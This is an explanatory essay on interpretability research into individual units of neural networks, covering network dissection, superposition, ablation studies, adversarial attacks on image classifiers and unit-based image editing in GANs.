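# Using individual units inside neural networks to control models and to explain adversarial attacks

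## What units are and what knowing them is supposed to give

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label for it, through a long series of simple calculations on numbers. Its units are the small elements that do these calculations. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each unit responds to, so finding out requires looking inside the trained network. Some units respond to things a person can name. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined networks that classify or generate pictures of places and found units that match trees, though nobody had taught those networks what a tree is.

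Looking for such units is part of interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its output. Researchers have proposed using the units to operate a model, change its output, and explain why tiny changes to an input can make it fail.

### Layers, units and activations

A small classifier of handwritten digits has all the parts that matter. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained one that reaches 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits.

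The network is a stack of layers, each working on the numbers produced by the layer below. The first layer holds 32 filters, which are small three-by-three grids of weights. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, adds up the nine products and adds a constant, the bias. A negative result becomes zero. The filter then slides to the next patch. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive tool that animates this sliding step for students, and calls a filter's outputs over the whole image its activation map. A three-by-three filter that stays inside a 28-by-28 image fits in 26 by 26 positions, so its map holds 676 numbers. The filter and its map together count as one unit, and each number in the map is the unit's activation at that position. A bright spot in the map means that the pattern in the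 weights occurs there.

The second layer also has 32 filters, but each takes all 32 maps of the first layer as input, so it responds to combinations of simple patterns. A pooling step then shrinks every map by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Two layers of 64 filters each and another pooling step follow. The next two layers have 200 units each, and each unit outputs a single number for the whole image instead of a map. The last step produces ten scores, one per digit, and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. The network has 592 units between the pixels and the scores, and 192 of them are filters.

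During training, the computer adjusts the weights and biases until the network correctly labels a large set of images. This procedure doesn't assign roles to the units between the input and the output. Wang and colleagues describe early layers of image networks as learning low-level features such as edges, and later layers as learning more complex features such as car headlights. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied has the same design on a larger scale. It has 13 layers of filters, and the last layer contains 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions.

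### Units and directions

For any one image, a layer of 200 units outputs 200 numbers. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a 200-dimensional space, with each unit as an axis. One can also measure the point along lines other than the axes, for example by adding one unit's activation to twice another's and subtracting a third's. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call such a weighted combination of a layer's units a direction. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

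A network may represent a property of its input along a direction that belongs to no single unit. Researchers use "feature" for any property the network represents, whether or not it has its own unit. A feature need not be a concept that people already have. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a protein-folding model that detects a chemical structure no chemist has yet described.

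The digit classifier's layer has only 200 units but infinitely many directions, so there has to be a reason to single out the units. Elhage and colleagues offer one that depends on the architecture. In the digit classifier, the rule that turns negative results into zero applies to each unit separately. This makes the units' axes different from all other directions and makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with them. Other representations have no such rule. In a word embedding, which stores each word as a list of numbers, one could apply a random invertible transformation to the whole space and undo it in the next set of weights. The model would behave identically with entirely different axes, so it makes little sense to ask what one axis means.

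*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave early evidence against treating individual units as special. The researchers took a network that reads digits and collected the images that most strongly activated single units. The images for each unit shared a visible feature, such as a rounded lower stroke. Images collected for random directions in the space of unit activations had just as much in common, and a second network, for photographs, gave the same result. The paper concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual units. The comparison relied on looking at a few top images per unit, so a finer measure might still find a difference. But it does make a set of similar-looking images very weak evidence that a particular unit is special.

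### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, a classifier of photographs, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no hidden element common to them all. Switching this unit off to remove cats would also remove some evidence of cars. Polysemantic units also make connections harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

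Superposition is the leading explanation for why such units exist. A space with 200 dimensions has room for only 200 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, the readings for features with overlapping directions rise or fall slightly. This does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a very small model with five features and two dimensions. The model kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time, spreading their directions out like the corners of a pentagon.

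If a network has more features than units, some units must represent more than one feature. But superposition and polysemanticity are not the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the more general condition that the axes fixed by the architecture need not match the feature directions learned in training. A network with more dimensions than features could still contain polysemantic units if its features lie at an angle to the axes.

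Units that correspond neatly to one feature are much more common in some networks than in others. Elhage and colleagues report that some units in the models they studied do this, but that it seems to be rare in large language models. Methods that work on single units therefore have more suitable units to work with in image networks than in text models.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

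An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model misreads it but a person would still read it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term, found one for every image they tried on every network they studied, and each was hard to tell from the original. Random noise is much less effective. When they distorted digits with noise so strong that a person could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. Carefully chosen changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

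An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give, such as 8 for an image of a 3, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks are harder, but they are better for studying units because researchers know both which class the attack must suppress and which it must produce.

No formula captures which altered images a person would still read correctly, so researchers instead measure the distance between the original and altered images and set a perturbation budget, the largest distance an attack may use. The two most common measures are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. On a 28-by-28 digit with brightness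 from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 measures 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 2.8 in the L2 norm, while flipping one pixel from black to white measures 1 in both. A budget is therefore meaningful only for a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

Projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker needs full access to the network and starts from a random point inside the budget. The computer calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction. It sets any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. It then recalculates the directions,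 because they change as the image changes, and repeats the process. For a targeted attack, it moves the pixels to reduce the error measured against the chosen wrong label. Because the search could get stuck at a poor solution, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The final errors were close together, with no outliers, though they acknowledge that a much more damaging perturbation might exist beyond the reach of such a search.

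The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces the chosen label, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty. The penalty measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the target leads. A constant sets the penalty's weight. If the constant is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore tries many values and keeps the smallest that works. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on networks with a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded every time.

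Projected gradient descent gives a success rate at a stated perturbation budget, while Carlini and Wagner's search gives the average distance at which the attack succeeds. Both methods are defined only in terms of pixels and the network's output, so any pattern in how the network's internal units change has to be discovered afterwards.

### The three proposed benefits

In 2020, Bau and colleagues argued for studying single units, and most later work on these uses can be compared with their argument. They first observe that a good accuracy score does not show how a network solves its task. They then argue that three things follow from knowing what the units do.

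Knowing what a model's units represent is supposed to give people an interface to the model and let them control it by manipulating the units directly. Bau and colleagues' example is a painting program in which the user picks a concept such as "dome" or "tree" from a palette and brushes it onto a generated picture, without editing pixels or network weights. To add a dome, the program forces 20 units associated with domes to a high activation at the chosen spot, and the rest of the network determines what the dome looks like and how it joins the roof. To erase one, the program sets those units to zero. Knowing the units is also supposed to help with security. Bau and colleagues propose that an attacker fools a classifier through the units that matter most for recognising a class. On this account, a targeted attack that makes a classifier label a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom lowers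 the activations of units for things like snow and raises those of units for things like beds.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

These proposals rest on four different claims, and a demonstration of one can easily pass for a demonstration of the next.

The claim that **a unit matches a concept** is about correlation. Across many images, the unit is active where the concept is present and quiet where it is absent. Labelled images provide evidence for this, and combining several tests provides better evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units respond to curves, including tests with artificial curves at controlled angles and a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduced the units' behaviour. They still did not rule out that something else might occasionally activate the same units.

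**A unit causes behaviour.** A unit could track snow reliably without any later part of the network using it. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* makes the general point that, without evidence of a causal role, one can dismiss a concept-like representation as a by-product. Bau and colleagues raise the same concern about their own correlations. Testing for a causal role means switching the unit off or forcing it on and recording what changes. Conversely, the cat-and-car unit may well affect the output even though no single concept describes it.

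**Changing the unit is useful to someone.** An intervention can have a large and reliable effect that nobody wants, or one that a simpler method achieves with less damage. To show that an intervention is useful, researchers need people with a task, a measure of whether those people got what they wanted, and a rival method for comparison. Bau and colleagues illustrated their painting program with edited images and an online demonstration, which show that such edits are possible but don't compare the program with a rival method.

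**The unit's change explains an attack.** This is the hardest of the four claims to test, because a successful attack is bound to change some units. In the digit classifier, the ten scores depend on the image only through the 200 units of the layer before them, so an attack that turns a 3 into an 8 must change some of those units in a way that affects the score for 3 or for 8. It does not follow that the change is concentrated in a few units with recognisable labels rather than spread thinly over all 200, or that restoring those few units to their original activations would bring back the right answer. Even a full record of which units changed would not explain why a change to the image too faint to see could affect them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing explanations of adversarial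 examples fall short here because none gives a mechanism inside the network that accounts for why a particular perturbation works.

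## Finding units, labelling them and testing what they do

Comparing a unit's activations with labelled data can mislead because the label may describe only a small part of what activates the unit. Switching the unit off can also mislead because the network may perform just as well without it if other units have the same function.

### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an automatic way to label the units of an image network. The method compares each unit with a long list of visual concepts and gives it the name of the concept it matches best. In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a later version to their scene classifier, a network called VGG-16. The procedure has five steps:

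1. Run a large set of images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. Bau and colleagues used 36,500 photographs that the network had not seen in training.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions across all images. This level is the unit's threshold. Each unit needs its own, because some units output much larger numbers than others.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
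4. Mark where each concept appears. A separate segmentation model, which assigns concepts to the pixels of an image, does this for 1,825 objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's region with each concept's region. Keep the concept with the highest score as the unit's label, and ignore matches below 4%.

Let A be the set of positions where the unit is above its threshold, and C the set of positions where the concept is present. Then:

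IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Suppose the unit is active at 100 of the 10,000 positions in the images, the concept covers 300, and 60 are in both sets. The union contains 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 positions, so the IoU is 60/340, or about 18%.

The threshold keeps all scores low, so an 18% score is better than it looks. A unit that is active at 1% of positions can share at most that 1% with any concept. If the concept covers 10% of positions, the IoU can't exceed 10%, even when every active position lies on the concept. In the example, the concept covers 3% of positions, so the highest possible score is 33%. This method can never label a unit with a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions, because the IoU can't reach the 4% cutoff.

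The cutoff is still well above chance. If the unit in the example were active at 100 random positions, about three would fall on the concept, giving an IoU of 3/397, or 0.8%. Random activity at 1% of positions gives an expected score of about 1% at most, however common the concept is. The exact cutoff is a convention. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that moving the cutoff changes how many units get a label but not how networks rank against each other. Their version used a stricter activation threshold of 0.5% and a collection of images already labelled for 1,197 concepts.

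Part of the mismatch comes from the reference labels. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used has a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects when tested against human annotations, so a unit that located trees perfectly would still not match the model's labels.

A low score can also mean that most of what activates a unit isn't the labelled concept. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured this in the last filter layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and found that on average only 14% of a unit's strongly active area lay on the concept that network dissection had chosen for it. For the unit in the worked example, the figure is 60%, or 60 of its 100 active positions. It would help if studies reported this percentage next to the IoU, because it is much closer to what most readers will take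 a label to mean.

People accept many of the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed online workers image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The workers didn't know whether a person or the algorithm had written the phrase. For interpretable units in the last filter layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, 71% of votes approved the algorithm's labels and 91% approved the human ones. In the first layer, approval was 37% and 82%. Even in the last layer, only 39% of votes approved the texture labels. Some disagreements were about wording. For example, a person wrote "horizontal lines" where the algorithm chose "crosswalk". The algorithm can only choose from its list, so a unit that responds to something absent from the list gets a poor label or none.

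### What the labels show in a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained only to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In its last filter layer, they found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, such as airplanes and heads, matched more than one unit. Two layers earlier, they found units for fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

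Their main example is unit 150, which is labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training categories include airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and photographs of those places don't always show a plane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, two of which are airplanes. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing would score 50%.

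This is good evidence that the unit tracks airplanes, because the images came from a new source and the test didn't depend on the segmentation model. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. Suppose the rule is right for 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of other images. In a set of 1,000 images with one from each class, it would pick out about two airplanes and 144 other things. Strong activity in unit 150 would therefore be little reason, on its own, to expect an airplane.

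Labels also apply only to one set of trained weights, so anyone who retrains a model has to label its units again. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise scenes. Of the 256 units in its last filter layer, 139 kept their concept. One unit that had responded to white dogs responded to waterfalls afterwards.

### Single units against random directions

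Network dissection allows a stricter comparison of units with random directions than Szegedy and colleagues made, because it scores a unit over a whole dataset instead of the few images that activate it most.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues ran that comparison on the 256 units in AlexNet's last filter layer. They replaced the units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, each a mixture of all the original units. This rotates the axes of the space and loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, whereas it should have matched about as many if individual units were no better than random directions at matching concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number of matched concepts by less.

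The rotation barely changed how useful the layer was for classification. When the researchers retrained the later layers of the network, they reached 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

They also found a likely reason why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. For some random directions, such as the best match for heads, the top images looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

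I find this a convincing answer to the claim that units and random directions are equally interpretable, at least for this kind of network.

It does not show that units are the best directions, because a random direction is a weak baseline and a search might find better ones. The rotated layer still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the original, so an IoU above 4% is not enough to show that a unit has a special role.

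How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%), but its units matched far fewer concepts. They suspect the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

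### Labels that combine concepts

A single word is often too narrow or too broad for what a unit responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) lets labels combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination of 1,105 concepts would take too long, so the search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten labels with the highest IoU, and repeats.

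Network dissection labelled one unit in ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single word.

Across all 512 units in the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that gain is automatic, because a single concept is also a valid formula and allowing longer ones can't lower the best possible score. La Rosa and colleagues warn that length alone can inflate the score. The formulas are more useful for seeing whether the things that activate a unit are related.

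Mu and Andreas checked this by hand for 128 units. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that at least some concepts in the formula were unrelated. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These concepts look unrelated, but the images showed that the unit responds to vertical rails, which were not in the concept list.

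They also labelled units in a text model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One unit pushed the model towards "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. This is a shortcut, because a missing word doesn't make two sentences contradict each other. The better a formula fitted a unit in this model, the less accurate the model tended to be on inputs where that unit was active (correlation −0.60). In the image model, the correlation was positive (0.31). A unit that is easy to label may therefore implement a bad rule.

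### Descriptions in ordinary language

A fixed list of concepts leaves out anything its compilers didn't think of. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a system that writes an open-ended description of a unit, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". To train it, the researchers collected the 15 images that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 units in seven models and highlighted the active regions. They then asked three people per unit to describe what the regions had in common, which produced about 60,000 descriptions.

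MILAN learns two probabilities from these. One is the probability that a person would give description d for a particular set of highlighted regions E. The other is the probability that a person would give d for any unit at all. It generates candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of:

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that would suit almost any unit. The researchers gave it a weight of 0.2 because a full weight also penalised common words such as "the" and produced clumsy text.

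MILAN's descriptions of units it had not seen were compared with human descriptions using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas scored 0.01 to 0.03. The test favours MILAN because it had learned from human descriptions of the same kind. It also puts the formulas at a disadvantage, since they join terms with AND and OR and don't read like sentences. The scores are therefore better evidence of which labels sound human than of which best predict a unit's activations.

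MILAN mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. For a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes. A fluent description of half of what a polysemantic unit responds to is worse than an awkward formula that lists both halves, because the reader has no hint that anything is missing.

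### Describing units in language models

In a language model, a unit outputs one number for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers use other language models to write the labels, because no segmentation model covers everything a text might be about. In the usual method, which dates from 2023, a program collects passages in which the unit is highly active and marks the tokens where this happens. One language model, the explainer, reads the marked passages and proposes a description of the unit. Another, the simulator, is given only the description and unmarked text, and predicts the unit's activation at each token. If the description is "cities in Texas", the simulator should predict a high value at "Dallas" and a low one at "Chicago". The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

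This test is stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, because a vague description gives the simulator little information for predicting the unit's activations. But the test is still limited by the passages, because a description based on the words around the peak activation can miss a cause that appears earlier in the text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, examined 128 units from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model. For the passages that most strongly activated each unit, they estimated how much each earlier token had contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was increasingly further back.

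Their own system, ADAG, gives the explainer two other kinds of information: how much each input token contributed to the activation, and how much the activation raised or lowered the model's score for each possible next token. The description therefore covers both what activates the units and how they affect the output. ADAG describes groups of units with similar roles instead of single units.

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on questions such as which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. ADAG's descriptions of what activated eight groups of units had a mean score of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for labels written by people. Its descriptions of the groups' effect on the output scored 0.812, compared with 0.648 for people's. ADAG had an advantage because it wrote several candidates and kept the one with the best score, but the results still suggest that automatic descriptions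 can match human ones on a task that researchers already understand well. The results are weaker evidence about units whose role nobody has worked out.

### How labels go wrong

**Labels depend on the images used to produce them.** In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the images used for labelling, without changing the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, is too faint to see. In the last filter layer of VGG-16, it still changed about 6% of the labels from network dissection and 28.7% of MILAN's descriptions. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures rose to about 18% and 42%. The network dissection figures include every change of label, so some changes may be switches between two concepts with nearly equal scores.

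Deliberate changes did much more damage. Srivastava and colleagues used projected gradient descent to lower a unit's activation on its original concept and raise it on another. They altered less than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and changed the labels of 96% of the units they tested in that layer. They were able to choose the new label for 49%. In one case, they changed a unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images. A developer who supplies the images for an audit could use this method to hide a unit that responds to skin colour.

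In these experiments the labelling methods calculated correctly, and the unit was in fact more active on the altered beds. But a label describes how a unit behaves on a particular set of images, and it may not hold for images altered to mislead the network. This is a problem for any attempt to explain adversarial examples with labels from ordinary photographs.

**A high threshold hides weaker responses.** Network dissection uses only the strongest 1% of a unit's activations, or 0.5% in the earlier version. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found the formula that best described each range. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose.

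When the search is applied to weak activations, it always returns some formula, even if there is nothing to find. To see what it returns in that case, La Rosa and colleagues ran it on untrained networks and got combinations of common colours and general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey". In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the weakest range of activations were of this kind, but none of those for the two strongest ranges were. Comparing results with those from an untrained network takes little compute and would be a useful check for any labelling method.

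**Many units are polysemantic**, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. The share depends heavily on how much of a unit's activity is counted. Mu and Andreas put it at 31% when looking only at the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and put it at about 85% when they counted a unit as polysemantic unless the concepts it responded to were related across all five activation ranges. They stress that these judgements are subjective. Still, a label that fits a unit's strongest activations may be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes its moderate ones.

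**A unit may respond to context as well as to the labelled concept.** For example, a unit that responds to airplanes may partly be responding to the sky around them. One can test this by hiding everything in an image except the labelled concept and checking whether the unit's activations stay the same. La Rosa and colleagues did this for the labels from network dissection and measured an average similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean that the pattern of activation didn't change. This suggests that context affects many units, though some of the drop may come from the hiding itself, since an object on a blank background is an unusual image.

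### Switching units off

To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers ablate it by setting its activation to zero at every position, then measure what the network can no longer do. They don't retrain the network, because retraining would let other units take over the unit's role.

Bau and colleagues did this for each scene category separately. They tested how well VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. They then removed each of the 512 units in the last filter layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. The four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four together cut accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing. They ranked the units on the training images and measured the final scores on other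 images, so the result isn't just due to picking units that happened to matter on the test set.

In the reverse experiment, they kept only the top 20 units and removed the other 492. The network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, but its accuracy over all 365 categories fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. The 20 units were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient for it.

The pattern held across the 365 categories, with a different top 20 units for each. Removing the top 20 left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6% on average. Units that were important for many categories tended to have higher IoU scores than units that were important for one or none.

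This is strong evidence that the network relies on a small set of units for each category, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are right. Removing the snow unit makes the network worse at recognizing ski resorts, but the unit may also respond to other white surfaces, and ablation removes all of its responses at once. Showing that the network uses the unit to detect snow would take a further test, such as comparing the effect of ablation on images of ski resorts with and without visible snow.

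Redundancy can make ablation miss units that matter. If either of two units is enough to detect snow, removing one changes nothing, so testing units one at a time will rank both as unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some features are spread over several units in this way. Some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. Even after removing about 80% of the filters in the most important layers, the researchers could restore the network's performance to within four percentage points of the original. Removing units in groups helps, but researchers have to choose the groups. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, which could have missed redundant pairs. For ski resorts, at least, the remaining units could not make up for losing the top 20.

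### The dispute over class-selective units

Ablation studies have led to seemingly opposite conclusions about whether specialised units matter. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others, poorly predicted how important it was to the task. Networks that did well on new images also tended to depend less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

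Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with their own ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing any one unit does not lower overall accuracy, but found that it significantly lowers accuracy on specific classes. They concluded that individual units specialise in information relevant to a subset of classes.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. In a test with 365 equally common classes, a network that lost all ability to recognise just one class would lose at most 1/365 in overall accuracy, or 0.27 percentage points, so removing a unit that is essential to one class may barely change the average. In the ski resort experiment, removing the top 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but overall accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ski resorts can account for at most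 0.27 points of that 0.7-point drop, so more than half of the loss fell on other classes, which must have been using some of the same units.

The per-class result of Zhou, Sun and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for someone who wants to change or explain how a model handles one class, but it does not settle whether networks need selective units in general. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that earlier studies had mostly removed single units from trained networks or had altered selectivity only indirectly. A trained network may depend on its snow unit only because its later layers learned to use it. Another network might learn the same task with the information about snow spread over many units, and the only way to find out is to discourage selectivity during training and see whether accuracy falls.

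## Letting people edit images through units

Ablating a unit in a classifier shows up as a change in accuracy, but ablating units in an image generator can remove a tree from the pictures it generates. Bau and colleagues built their painting program on edits like this.

### How a generator makes a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other, a design explained in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing and Restoration* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and the generator to make the discriminator fail. The training images need no labels. After training, the generator works alone and turns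 each new list of random numbers into a new image.

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, which first learn to produce images of 4 by 4 pixels and gain layers during training until they reach full resolution. Each finished generator has 15 layers of filters that turn 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256 image of one kind of scene, such as a church or a kitchen. In the church generator, they edited the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each with a map of 8 by 8 positions. Edits are coarse because each position covers about 32 by 32 pixels of the image.

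A unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in the photograph, but a unit in a generator activates before the pixels are produced, so it can't be responding to a tree in the image. As with a classifier, a match between the unit's activation and trees in the image doesn't show that the unit has a causal role. To test that, researchers have to force the unit on and off.

Network dissection works on a generator if the segmentation model marks concepts in the generated picture instead of in an input photograph. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found the most units for objects and their parts in the fifth layer, which had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. An earlier paper, *GAN Dissection* by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), shows why an editing tool has to use a middle layer. In a living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer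 matched objects, and units in the last layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

### The painting procedure

The painting program prepares a list of units for each concept in advance, and the user's brush then changes only those units:

1. Generate a large set of images and compute the IoU of every unit in the chosen layer with every concept.
2. For each concept on the palette, such as "door", keep the 20 units with the highest IoU.
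3. Record each unit's threshold from network dissection.
4. Where the user paints the concept, set its 20 units to their thresholds. Where the user erases it, set them to zero.
5. Run the remaining layers to turn the altered maps into pixels.

The other 492 units keep their activations at the painted positions, and all 512 keep them everywhere else. The later layers can therefore fit the new object to its surroundings.

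In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had chosen the units by their effect instead of by IoU alone. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units on a concept as:

effect = (amount of the concept with the units forced on) − (amount with the units forced to zero)

Both amounts are averages over many images and positions. There are far too many sets of 20 units to test them all, so the researchers gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that determined how strongly to force it. They set the starting weights from the IoU scores, then adjusted them by computer to increase the effect, with a penalty for large weights. They kept the 20 units with the largest weights. They used 20 for every concept to compare concepts and models on equal terms, so the number does not imply that a generator uses 20 units per object.

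The palette can contain only concepts that have units. The same researchers showed online workers the images that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. Only 201 of the units had a word that at least half of the workers' labels agreed on.

### Erasing trees

Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in the church generator that best matched trees, then used the segmentation model to count tree pixels in 10,000 random images. The number fell by 53.3%. The images looked about as realistic as before, and other objects, such as buildings, stayed the same.

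Where a tree had covered part of a building, the edited picture showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. But the later layers could instead have made up a plausible wall once the signal for a tree was gone. Either way, someone editing a picture has no hole to fill by hand.

However, almost half of the tree pixels remained, and some objects are much harder to erase. In *GAN Dissection*, ablating 20 units per object in a generator of conference rooms removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

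Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the training photographs nearly always contain it, as photographs of conference rooms contain chairs. A simpler explanation is that some objects have more matching units than the 20 the researchers ablated. One layer of a dining-room generator had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables, and one layer of a living-room generator had 65 that matched sofas. Ablating 20 sofa units would leave 45 in place. Repeating the experiment with all the matching units ablated would help distinguish the two explanations.

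In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matched windows, and a threshold on its highest activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so Bau and colleagues concluded that other units could probably produce them too. A tool that zeroes only the units labeled for an object will miss any others that can produce it.

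### Adding doors

To test whether units can add an object, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their thresholds at one position at a time. They repeated this at every position of the map in 10,000 church pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never on trees or in the sky.

The doors also varied in size, style and placement to suit the building, even though the 20 units had the same activations each time. Sometimes the edit enlarged an existing door.

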